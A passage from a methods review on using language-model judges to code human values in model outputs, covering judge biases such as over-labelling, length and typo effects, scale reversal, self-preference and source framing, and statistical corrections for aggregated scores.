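The models in the confusion study saw only the names of the values, and the evidence that adding definitions would help is mixed. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, tested prompts for labelling morals and values in 16 datasets. Definitions did not significantly improve labelling of the five moral foundations, but they seemed to help with a less familiar theory that divides morality into seven kinds of cooperation. For that theory, the prompt with definitions scored best on four of the seven categories, and the same prompt without them scored best on two. Models' training data probably already includes many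 descriptions of the famous theories, so another general description adds little.

Rules about specific boundaries look more promising. In a later study of Schwartz's values, *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) revised their prompts after examining the errors, which reduced wrong attributions and brought the labels closer to experts' labels. They also used recurring errors to decide which labels an expert should check.

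Coders could resolve the worst confusion, between universalism and benevolence, by checking who benefits. "Every child in this city deserves a good school" would be universalism because it covers children the writer has never met, while "Help your sister's children find a good school" would be benevolence. To separate conformity from security, coders could check whether the text's reasons for following a rule would still apply if breaking it were safe.

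Ranked labels recover some of the lost information. When a model's first choice was wrong, its second or third choice was right 67.7 per cent of the time, whereas two random guesses from the remaining nine values would include the right one 22 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.5 per cent for errors between adjacent values and 47.2 per cent for other errors. A researcher can use the rankings to send texts to a human coder when universalism and benevolence both appear among the three choices. This is better than counting all three choices equally, which would code every text as expressing three values. With enough human labels, a researcher can also estimate the error rates and correct the totals by formula.

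### Finding too many values

A judge that must choose one value per text can only move labels from one value to another. If it may mark several, it can also add values that people don't see in the text.

In Milkova and Rudnev's first study, three experts judged posts one value at a time, and GPT-4 labelled each post five times. A label counted if at least three of the five runs assigned it. Under this rule, the model found 89 per cent of the values that most of the experts had marked, but only 44 per cent of its labels matched theirs. It therefore assigned about two labels for every one the experts assigned (89 divided by 44).

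The excess varied widely between values. The table gives this ratio for each value, under the majority rule and under a rule requiring all five runs to agree.

| Value | Labels per expert label, 3 of 5 runs | Labels per expert label, 5 of 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Self-direction | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Stimulation | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Power | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Hedonism | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Benevolence | 1.6 | 0.9 |
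| Security | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Achievement | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Conformity | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Tradition | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Requiring all five runs to agree brings the total number of labels close to the experts', but the profile is still wrong, which a researcher who checked only the total would miss. Universalism still gets two and a half times as many labels as it should, and conformity gets half as many as it should.

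The experts are an imperfect standard. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.16 for universalism. An expert may also have answered no because a neighbouring value seemed to fit better. Some of the excess may therefore come from strict experts rather than a loose judge.

Universalism was the most overcounted value in this study, but in the confusion study the models assigned it too rarely, to 5.8 per cent of texts instead of 10 per cent. The two studies used different models, texts and tasks. A judge may choose benevolence when allowed only one value, but add universalism when allowed several. Researchers therefore shouldn't use error rates from one task to correct results from the other.

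Long checklists make over-attribution worse. If Anthropic's labeller wrongly marked 1 per cent of the absent values on its list of 339, it would add about three false labels to every conversation. The earlier open-ended extraction produced an average of only four labels per conversation.

One remedy is to ask about all the values in a single prompt. Chen and colleagues compared this with a separate prompt for each moral foundation, using GPT-4o-mini on Reddit comments. The single prompt raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. Separate prompts also improved when they included the labels already assigned for the other four foundations, so the gain seems to come from comparing the categories. F1 alone doesn't show whether the separate prompts produced too many labels or too few. The result fits Milkova and Rudnev's finding that experts agreed more when they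 could see the whole list.

Judges can differ in strictness even when they use the same prompt. The two judges in *Lessons Without Borders?* both used the MoVa prompt, yet Gemini assigned values far more readily than GPT-4o. They still agreed on 85.3 per cent of the yes-or-no labels, and their rankings of the values by frequency were nearly the same (a correlation of 0.867). The judges probably differ mainly in how much evidence it takes for them to assign a value. Using the same judge for every model removes much of this difference from comparisons between models, but a statement such as "30 per cent of responses express security" still depends heavily on the judge.

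### Longer answers, more labels

A longer answer gives the judge more chances to find a value that isn't there. Suppose a judge has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly seeing power in any sentence, independently of the others. An answer of 5 sentences then has a 9.6 per cent chance of receiving the label, and an answer of 20 sentences has a 33 per cent chance. If one model writes longer answers than another, it will seem to value power more, even if neither model expresses that value.

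Direct evidence for value labels is limited. In Milkova and Rudnev's study, the distance between GPT-4's labels and the experts' on Schwartz's circle increased with post length (standardised coefficient 0.44), though this doesn't necessarily mean that longer posts received more labels. In the confusion study, length had no detectable effect on accuracy, but the texts were short and each could have only one main value. The problem probably matters most when judges can assign several labels to long responses. The ritual study is consistent with this, since its models marked more absent features as present in longer texts.

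Length also affects other kinds of rating. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that when a medical answer was twice as long, its rubric score tended to be 0.59 higher, even among answers to the same question scored by the same judge. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), longer responses tended to score higher for sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement. The judges may have been reacting to length, or the longer responses may have contained more praise. In one category, short effusive responses got the highest scores, which suggests that length wasn't the only cause.

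The same difficulty arises with values, because a longer answer can express more of them. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) varied how many arguments five models gave in their long answers. Value preferences correlated only weakly between answers with different numbers of arguments. Measurement error could explain some of this inconsistency, but a model that has to find more arguments may also include considerations it would otherwise have left out.

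*The Granularity Gap* recommends fixing the length of responses. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it also removes a real difference, since a model that usually writes at length may also mention more values. Researchers could collect both natural and fixed-length answers and see whether the ranking changes. To isolate the judge's error, they could also add sentences that only restate the user's question. Any extra labels the judge then assigns are false.

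### Typos that turn neutral answers into stances

Spelling and punctuation can also shift labels in one direction. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, tested this on 3,822 responses that Llama 3.1 8B wrote to questions about two named people. In one question, two employees were working a double shift, one was exhausted by noon, and the model had to say who lacked stamina. Judges labelled each response as supporting the first person, the second or neither.

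The researchers then added one of five kinds of noise:

- typos, such as swapped, missing or neighbouring letters
- informal spelling, such as "u" for "you", with stretched vowels and endings such as "lol"
- missing punctuation and capitals
- informal spelling with words such as "lah" and "yaar" from other varieties of English
- a combination of the first three

The researchers varied the amount of noise and compared each judge's labels for the noisy text with its labels for the clean text. The table shows the results for typos and for combined noise at the level they consider closest to real user text. "Added" means a neutral label became a stance for one person, and "lost" means the reverse.

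| Judge | Added, typos | Lost, typos | Added, combined | Lost, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 | 288 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 | 178 | 19 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 | 36 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 28 | 38 |

With Llama as the judge, typos alone raised the share of responses that seemed to take a side from 44.7 to about 51 per cent. With GPT-5.4 the share hardly changed, and the small excess of lost labels under combined noise could easily be chance. The responses came from 42 questions with different pairs of names. With Llama under combined noise, added stances outnumbered lost ones for 41 of these questions, so the pattern didn't depend on a few odd ones.

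Ryu and colleagues think the judge must weigh the whole response to label it neutral, while a single readable fragment can suggest a side. In one example, a response mentioned only one of the two people and the judge first labelled it neutral. After the researchers added typos, the judge labelled it as supporting that person.

The results show that weak judges invent stances, but they don't show that those stances are prejudiced, as the word "bias" in the title might suggest. The researchers counted any move from neutral to a side as bias, without checking whether the judge had chosen the person who fit the stereotype. They also didn't have people confirm that the noisy text kept its meaning.

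Model responses usually have few typos, so this matters less when comparing models with each other than when comparing them with people. If a researcher used a weak judge to code tidy model answers and hastily typed forum posts, the people would seem more opinionated than they are. The best-supported remedy is a more robust judge. Before using one, a researcher can add combined noise to some clean texts and count the labels that change in each direction. Correcting spelling before coding might also help, but Ryu and colleagues didn't test it.

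### Which end of the scale is 1

Many value judges return a number, and the way a scale is numbered can affect the rating. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested seven judges on five collections of model and system outputs. They kept the description of each quality level but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant "very poor". They then converted each reversed score *s* back to the usual scale with

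*s*′ = (*s*ₘᵢₙ + *s*ₘₐₓ) − *s*

which is 6 − *s* on a five-point scale. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same converted score. Since judges can also change their scores when nothing in the prompt changes, the researchers ran the normal scale twice for comparison. The table shows the results for four judges on ratings of summaries.

| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same score when reversed | Difference (points) |
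|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 81% | 78% | 3 |

Reversing the scale affects Gemma much more than GPT-5.4. The two look equally reliable on the reversed scale, but Gemma almost always repeats its scores when the numbers stay the same. Across seven judges and five collections, reversal reduced agreement in 34 of 35 combinations, and by more than 2 points in 30.

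The audit covered ratings of quality, and nobody has run the same test on value scales. Reversal could also affect several value scales of the same form, including Poole and Jahanbakhsh's six-point scale, Parappan and Henao's five-point scale, and the 0–6 scale on which Epstein and colleagues had GPT-4o rate values. On Fu and colleagues' political scale, it would put the extreme right at −10. Labels in words, such as "supports" and "opposes", avoid this problem, although their order in the prompt might still matter.

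A judge's preference for high numbers would not change a profile if it were equally strong for every value, because subtracting the average across values would remove it. The audit gives some reason to expect the effect to differ between values. For six of the seven judges, reversal mattered least when they checked a summary's facts against its source, and most when they judged its coherence or relevance. Judging how central self-direction is to a piece of advice seems closer to judging relevance than to checking a fact. Ratings of concern for nature may be less affected because it often appears in distinctive words.

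Reversal is more useful for testing a judge than for correcting its scores. A researcher can rate a few hundred responses in both directions, calculate the profile from each, and choose another judge if the order of the values changes. Averaging the normal and converted scores brought judges closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, but averaging any two runs can reduce noise. When Kim and colleagues compared this mixed average with the average of two normal runs and the average of two reversed runs, it didn't clearly beat both in any of 20 comparisons. For Gemma on one set of preference data, it was 2.84 percentage points more accurate than two normal runs but only 0.19 points more accurate than two reversed ones.

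## Biases that depend on who the judge is

Some labelling errors depend on the relationship between the judge and the text. A judge may favour text that it or a related model wrote, which researchers call self-preference. It may label the same sentence differently when a different party or country is named. It may also share assumptions with the models it assesses, so they agree with each other but not with people. Hiding names does not correct for shared assumptions, so the remedy depends on which problem a study has.

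### A judge's own work, or work labelled as its own

A judge that scores its own answers highly may be biased, or its answers may be better. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to separate these explanations by having models select text instead of writing it. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed pool of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. No judge could recognise its own phrasing, because every sentence came from the pool. The models' choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a selection 50.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

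When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher than the others, while a small Qwen model rated its own 0.90 points lower. But most of the other judges liked Kimi's selections too. After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the generosity of each judge, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. This fell to zero when they left out two judges that gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores. When they instead kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, they found no reliable average effect but wide variation, so an individual judge could still favour or penalise its own work.

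Labels saying whose work was being judged had a clearer effect. For each judge, the researchers chose 40 pairs of selections that it had rated almost equally, one its own and one another model's. They presented each selection both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label, while the real source changed them by only 0.02. Compared with their blind ratings, six of the ten judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro raised scores for "own" work but did not lower them for "other" work, while GPT-5.5 lowered scores for "other" work but did not raise them for "own" work. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but "other" work by more.

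The team repeated the experiment with research proposals, rated from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised scores for novelty by 0.24 points but lowered scores for feasibility by 0.12. The label can therefore change the balance between qualities, rather than just making a judge more generous. This matters for value profiles because they also describe a balance between qualities.

### Text from the same family

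Most value judges read prose, where a model's style is visible. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers to 100 questions from 20 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers to a question as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing every pair in both orders. The researchers calculated self-preference as

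β = ρ − ρ₀

Here ρ is the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer both times. The baseline, ρ₀, comes from pairs of other models' answers. The researchers designated one answer in each of these pairs as the target and counted how often the judge chose it both times. LongCat Flash Chat chose its own answer in 74.1 per cent of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4 per cent, so its β was 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3 per cent, against a baseline of 42.2 per cent. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear preference.

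These scores probably reflect more than self-preference. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on the average answer, about twice the gap that counted as equal quality. The baseline also corrects for how often a judge makes no firm choice, but not for which styles it prefers. Either answer in a pair is equally likely to be the target, so ρ₀ is about half the share of pairs in which the judge made a firm choice. A model that writes in bullet points and favors them in any answer would still get a high β.

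Yang and colleagues reduced the measured bias by 31.5 per cent on average by having the judge compare two answers instead of scoring each one separately. The judge picked the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, and the majority of these five choices determined the overall winner.

Keeping the text fixed and changing the judge gives a fairer measure. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues did this in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) with four families of open-weight models from 2024. One judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. No judge saw its own answers, because a different model from its family wrote them. The table shows the average support each family received, where 50 per cent means winning half the time.

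| Family that wrote the answer | Support from its own family's judge | Support from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every family's answers did better with its own judge than with the other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The Yi judge's scores alone don't show this, because that judge gave Yi's answers no more support than it gave other families' answers. Yi's answers were the weakest, and the other judges gave them even less support than the Yi judge did.

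Familiar wording may explain much of the effect. On average, judges assigned roughly twice the probability to each token in their own family's text. When the researchers accounted for this difference in predictability, the family effect shrank by 61 per cent. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since predictable text may also be better. But a familiarity explanation would fit the absence of self-preference in the story experiment, where every selection drew on the same sentences.

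The make-up of a panel also affected who won. A panel in which a single judge shared a family with one of the candidates gave a different result from a panel balanced across the four families in 18.5 per cent of comparisons. Some of these differences probably reflect inconsistent judging rather than family preference, since the judges named a different winner in 55.4 per cent of pairs when the order changed.

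### From quality ratings to value labels

In all of these experiments, judges chose the better text or rated its quality. Coding values is a different task, and a judge that rates a response highly will not necessarily label it as expressing more security. The biases should carry over least to yes-or-no codes with strict rules, such as whether the advice recommends keeping some savings. They should carry over more to labels that double as praise, such as honesty or warmth, because a judge that favors a text may apply those labels in doubtful cases. This is a concern for Anthropic's comparison of Claude models, in which a Claude model assigned the labels.

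Ratings of strength most resemble the quality ratings in these studies. When people used Poole and Jahanbakhsh's six-point scale, their ratings of irrelevant values and the most important ones differed by only 1.2 points on average. If an "own" label moved value ratings by 0.4 points, the shift would be a third of that difference. To test for this, a researcher can have the judge code the same few hundred responses with no label, with an "own" label and with an "other" label, then compare the three profiles.

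### The party or author attached to a statement

People who code political texts respond to party names. In a 2018 experiment by Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer, ten coders read 200 statements on immigration from Austrian manifestos. Each statement could appear without a party name or be attributed to the Greens, the Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave all five versions to two GPT models and two Llama models, which labelled each statement as positive, neutral or negative towards immigration.

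| Party named | Change in "positive" labels (points) | Change in "negative" labels (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats | +6.7 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party | −15.9 | +17.2 |

Naming the People's Party also shifted labels towards "negative", but by less. People reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party, whereas the models also reacted to the centrist parties. In an analysis that accounts for differences between statements, naming the Greens raised the probability of a "positive" label by 22 percentage points for people and 45.6 for the models. The party name also affected GPT-4o's measured agreement with the human coders. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for statements labelled as Social Democratic and 0.37 for those labelled as the Freedom Party's.

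These models are old, and the shifts don't necessarily come from the judge's own politics. A promise of a "modern and objective immigration policy" probably means something different from the Freedom Party than from the Greens, and a politically neutral reader could take that into account. Whether doing so is an error depends on the codebook. The party name should affect the label only if coders are meant to label what the speaker probably means, rather than just what the sentence supports.

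*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) comes closer to measuring a judge's own attitudes. Four models evaluated 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics, with different claims about who had written them. When no source was given, the models agreed closely with each other. When the prompt attributed a statement to a Chinese author, agreement scores fell in all four models, and fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, whose developer is Chinese. A researcher therefore can't guess the direction of a judge's bias from where its developer is based. Judges that agree on anonymous text can also still be biased by information about the author.

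Neither experiment tests whether a judge's moral outlook affects which values it identifies. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, people's own values had this effect for some of the values studied. A researcher could test this by instructing the same judge to adopt different priorities and checking which labels change.

### Hiding the countries from the judge

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026), a newer study that checked its own judge, asked seven open-weight models about invented breaches of international law, such as an act of aggression, then swapped the aggressor and the victim. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the difference between the two responses from 0 to 3 on each of wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and responsibility, for a total of up to 15. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than they treated fictional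 countries or countries with no recent conflict. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma 4 31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5 122B.

Some of this could have come from Claude's views of the countries. Abboud and colleagues therefore took 1,050 pairs of responses, replaced the countries' names with "Country X" and "Country Y", replaced the names of their capitals and leaders too, and had Claude score the responses again. Scores fell by 0.25 points for countries in conflict or tension and by 0.05 for fictional ones, so knowing the real countries added about 0.20 points. That is small compared with Qwen's gap but less so compared with Gemma's. The ranking of the seven models didn't change.

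A second judge, GLM-4.7, gave totals 1.5 to 2.2 points higher but ranked the models almost identically. The two judges' scores led to the same conclusion in 19 of 21 statistical comparisons.

The results were less stable when the researchers asked which country a model had favoured. For 11 of 24 countries, the answer moved closer to an even split once Claude couldn't see the names.

| Country | Share of pairs favouring it, names visible | Names hidden |
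|---|---|---|
| Israel | 78% | 50% |
| United States | 79% | 54% |
| South Korea | 84% | 65% |
| Ukraine | 82% | 72% |

The models appear to favour Israel in most of these comparisons when the names are visible, but not when they are hidden. Claude's own views may have influenced its judgments, or it may have needed knowledge of the countries to interpret the responses properly. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the numbers for each country are small. But nobody could have detected the problem from the total scores alone. Value studies face the same risk, because a judge that knows whose tradition a text is discussing could count the references to it correctly and still misjudge which ones express support.

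### When judges and models share a picture of a good assistant

Judges and the models they assess learn from similar text and often go through similar training. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found a possible effect of this similarity while testing whether models describe themselves accurately. The 25 models, from 17 developers, each answered 300 items about their own behaviour 30 times. Most items were statements such as "I state things plainly without qualifying language". Contreras derived five traits from the answers: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with them), deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

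Each model then answered 20 everyday prompts five times, which gave 2,500 open-ended samples. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them on the five traits. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated every sample except those from its own provider's models. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-description and people | Self-description and judges | People and judges |
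|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions barely predicted people's ratings. For example, people rated guardedness more reliably than any other trait, yet their ratings had a slightly negative correlation with the models' self-descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

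Responsiveness is the trait that raises doubts about the model judges. Self-descriptions correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.53 but with people's at only 0.18, so a researcher who checked them against model judges alone would have thought them fairly accurate. The correlation with the judges' ratings didn't weaken when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks. One possible explanation is that training gives the judges and the models they rate the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

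The evidence for that explanation is suggestive at best. If a single underlying trait accounted for all three measures, and each measure rose with it, their correlations should satisfy

*r*(self, people) ≥ *r*(self, judges) × *r*(people, judges)

The right-hand side is about 0.3, and the observed 0.18 falls below it. With only 25 models, many from the same developers, the shortfall could easily be due to chance. The direct comparison of 0.53 with 0.18 gave an uncorrected *p*-value of 0.042, which would not remain significant after correction for the five traits. An earlier version of the paper reported stronger evidence, which weakened when Contreras corrected a scoring error. Agreement between the judges on responsiveness was 0.53, below the 0.65 that the study's plan required.

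For verbosity, the judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87 and people's at 0.44. Contreras takes this as a sign that judges nearly reduce verbosity to length, but part of the gap comes from noise. People rated far fewer samples, and the reliability of their verbosity scores was only 0.31, so even a perfect link with word count would give a correlation of about 0.56 (the square root of 0.31). Dividing 0.44 by 0.56 gives roughly 0.79, much closer to the judges' figure, so people may rely on length almost as much as the judges do.

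In value coding, the concern is greatest for broad, flattering categories. If the judge and the tested model both associate an encouraging tone with caring about the user, the judge may label a response as benevolent when people would see it as only polite. Agreement between such labels and the model's self-reported values would then be weak evidence that either is accurate.

### What a larger panel can't remove

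As with the panel of three judges described earlier, a larger panel removes only the errors that its members don't share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with

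*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and *r* = 0.391, *n* is 2.18. However many similar judges join, *n* can't exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.6. The first five already provide 1.96.

The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member 71.8 per cent. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. On 51 pairs, all nine judges were wrong, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

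These were partly ambiguous sentences rather than value-laden advice, and several of the judges are now old, so the correlation for value labels could be higher or lower. But the shared errors leaned towards one label, which matters for any profile. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their mistakes were wrongly seeing a contradiction, although contradictions made up only 16.5 per cent of the reference labels.

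An error with a direction survives any amount of averaging. Suppose each judge's benevolence score for a model equals the true score plus a shared error *b* and an error of its own, *eⱼ*. The average of *k* judges is then

true score + *b* + (*e*₁ + … + *eₖ*) / *k*

The last term shrinks as the panel grows, but *b* stays the same. If every judge tends to label universalism as benevolence, and this adds 8 points to the benevolence score with a panel of three, it will also add 8 points with a panel of 30.

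Human labels can reveal the shared error because they come from outside the group of models. People should code a sample of text from every tested model, since the error may be larger for some models than for others. They should code without seeing the judge's labels or the author's name, since people in the Austrian experiment also reacted to names.

Researchers can remove the simplest source of family preference by choosing judges from outside the tested families, as Abboud and colleagues did, or by barring each judge from rating its own provider's models, as Contreras did. Neither step can remove assumptions that most current models share, and Kohli's nine judges made correlated errors even though they came from seven families. If no outside judge is available, researchers can balance the families on the panel and report how the profile changes when each judge is left out.

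Masking authorship means removing model names and phrases such as "As Claude, I", and not telling the judge who wrote the text. When names within the text matter, replacing only the obvious ones isn't enough. In the Poli-Bias check, GLM-4.7 still identified both countries in about 45 per cent of pairs when only the country names were replaced. Replacing capitals, leaders and well-known places as well reduced this to about 10 per cent.

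Masking can remove evidence a coder needs. If a model advises a user to go home for Diwali and the masked version says only "go home for the event", the coder can no longer see the support for tradition. A sensible compromise is to have the judge code a few hundred responses both with and without the names, and send the ones whose labels change to human coders.

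## From labels to model scores: aggregation and correction

After labeling every response, a researcher has to combine the labels into model scores. There are several reasonable ways to do this, and they can rank the same two models differently.

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 100 prompts. Model A supports security in 50 answers and opposes it in 20. Model B supports it in 40 and never opposes it. The simplest score is the share of answers that support security, which is 0.50 for A and 0.40 for B. A mean signed score counts support as +1, opposition as −1 and everything else as 0, which gives +0.30 for A and +0.40 for B. A relative score subtracts the model's average signed score across all ten of Schwartz's values from its signed score for security. If that average is +0.10 for A and +0.25 for B, their relative scores are +0.20 and +0.15.

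| Score for security | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that support it | 50% | 40% | A |
| Mean signed score | +0.30 | +0.40 | B |
| Signed score relative to the model's own average | +0.20 | +0.15 | A |

The share measures how often a user will get advice that supports security. The signed score is higher for B because A's 20 opposing answers cancel 20 of its supporting ones. The relative score comes closest to what Schwartz means by a priority. B supports most values more often than A does, so security stands out less in B's profile.

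As with Schwartz's questionnaires, subtracting the average keeps a general tendency towards high scores from distorting the profile. But relative scores always add up to zero, so if a model starts supporting benevolence more often, its relative score for security falls even if its advice about security hasn't changed. Researchers should choose which score to use before they see the results.

### Five answers to one prompt

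A score also needs an error bar. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the prompts in a study as a sample from all the prompts a researcher could have used. If *n* responses are independent and a share *p* of them support a value, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of *p*. With 500 responses and a share of 40 per cent, the interval extends 4.3 percentage points on either side.

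But 500 responses often means five responses to each of 100 prompts. If a prompt mentions a sick parent, all five responses will probably support benevolence, so the last four add little information. With *k* responses per prompt and an average correlation *r* between them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. A correlation of 0.5 triples the variance and widens the margin to 7.4 points. If all five responses always got the same label, the 500 responses would be no more informative than 100, and the margin would be 9.6 points.

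Miller found effects of this size in real tests. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large when the calculation accounted for this grouping. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, it was 1.88 times as large. Studies of values often group their questions in the same way, because they reuse templates or translate prompts.

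The simplest remedy is to average the responses to each prompt and calculate the standard error from those averages. Extra responses to the same prompts soon add little. In an example where the prompts' chances of getting a label are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, Miller calculates that collecting two responses per prompt instead of one cuts the variance by a third. Four responses cut it by half, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds.

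Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the noise, although the Swedish study of political issues used that setting. A model that normally supports security in 60 per cent of its answers to a prompt may do so every time at temperature zero, which raises the prompt's score from 0.6 to 1. Differences between prompts grow, and the overall average can shift.

When two models answer the same prompts, the researcher should calculate the difference between them on each prompt. The standard error of the average difference is

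√(*SE*ₐ² + *SE*ᵦ² − 2*r* *SE*ₐ*SE*ᵦ)

where *r* is now the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. If each model's score has a margin of 7.4 points and *r* is 0.5, the difference also has a margin of 7.4 points. Treating the models as unrelated would give 10.5 points, so pairing can reveal a difference that would otherwise look like noise.

### How judge errors change a base rate

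All of these error bars assume that the labels are right. Sensitivity and specificity describe how often a judge's labels are wrong. Sensitivity is the proportion of texts expressing a value in which the judge marks that value, and specificity is the proportion of texts without the value that the judge leaves unmarked. Both depend on reference labels, which usually come from people.

Suppose a value is present in a true share θ of texts. The judge correctly marks sensitivity × θ of all the texts. It also wrongly marks a fraction (1 − specificity) of the remaining 1 − θ. Adding the two gives the share the researcher sees:

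observed = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

For example, two models might both support a value in 20 per cent of their texts, and a judge might have a sensitivity of 0.8 for both. Among texts that lack the value, the judge might wrongly mark 5 per cent of those from a model that writes briefly and 15 per cent of those from a model that writes at length.

- Brief model: 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.20
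- Wordy model: 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.28

The wordy model appears to support the value 40 per cent more often than the brief one, although both support it equally often. The brief model's score is right only because the judge's errors happen to cancel out, as it misses the value in 4 per cent of the texts and wrongly finds it in another 4 per cent. With 1,000 independent texts from each model, the 8-point gap would have a margin of error of under 4 points, so this false difference would pass an ordinary significance test.

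A researcher who knows the error rates can solve the equation for the true share:

θ = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the wordy model, the corrected rate is (0.28 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.65, or 20 per cent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with error rates estimated from texts that people have also labelled.

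The error rates must be measured on texts from the model being corrected. If the researcher measured them on the brief model and reused them for the wordy one, the corrected score would be (0.28 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 31 per cent, which is further from the truth than the raw 28 per cent. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a severe case with biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

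The interval was so wide because the denominator was small. The denominator equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that marks texts at random, and for Gemma's biology answers it was only 0.09. Dividing by such a small number magnifies every error in the estimates. Fiedler recommends reporting the sensitivity, specificity and denominator for each model, and weakening the conclusion when the denominator is small or differs between models.

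### Correcting with a human-coded subset

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the average directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The judge labels all the texts, and people label a random subset. The corrected share is

judge's share of all texts + (human share − judge's share in the subset)

Suppose the judge marks 28 per cent of the wordy model's texts. In the subset, it marks 29 per cent and people mark 21 per cent. The judge's share is therefore 8 points too high there, and the corrected share is 28 − 8 = 20 per cent. The method works however biased the judge is, because the subset was chosen at random, so the judge's average error in it should match its average error across all the texts.

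The correction removes bias, but its precision depends on the judge. If *n* texts have human labels and *N* have only the judge's, the 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √(*s*²(difference)/*n* + *s*²(judge)/*N*)

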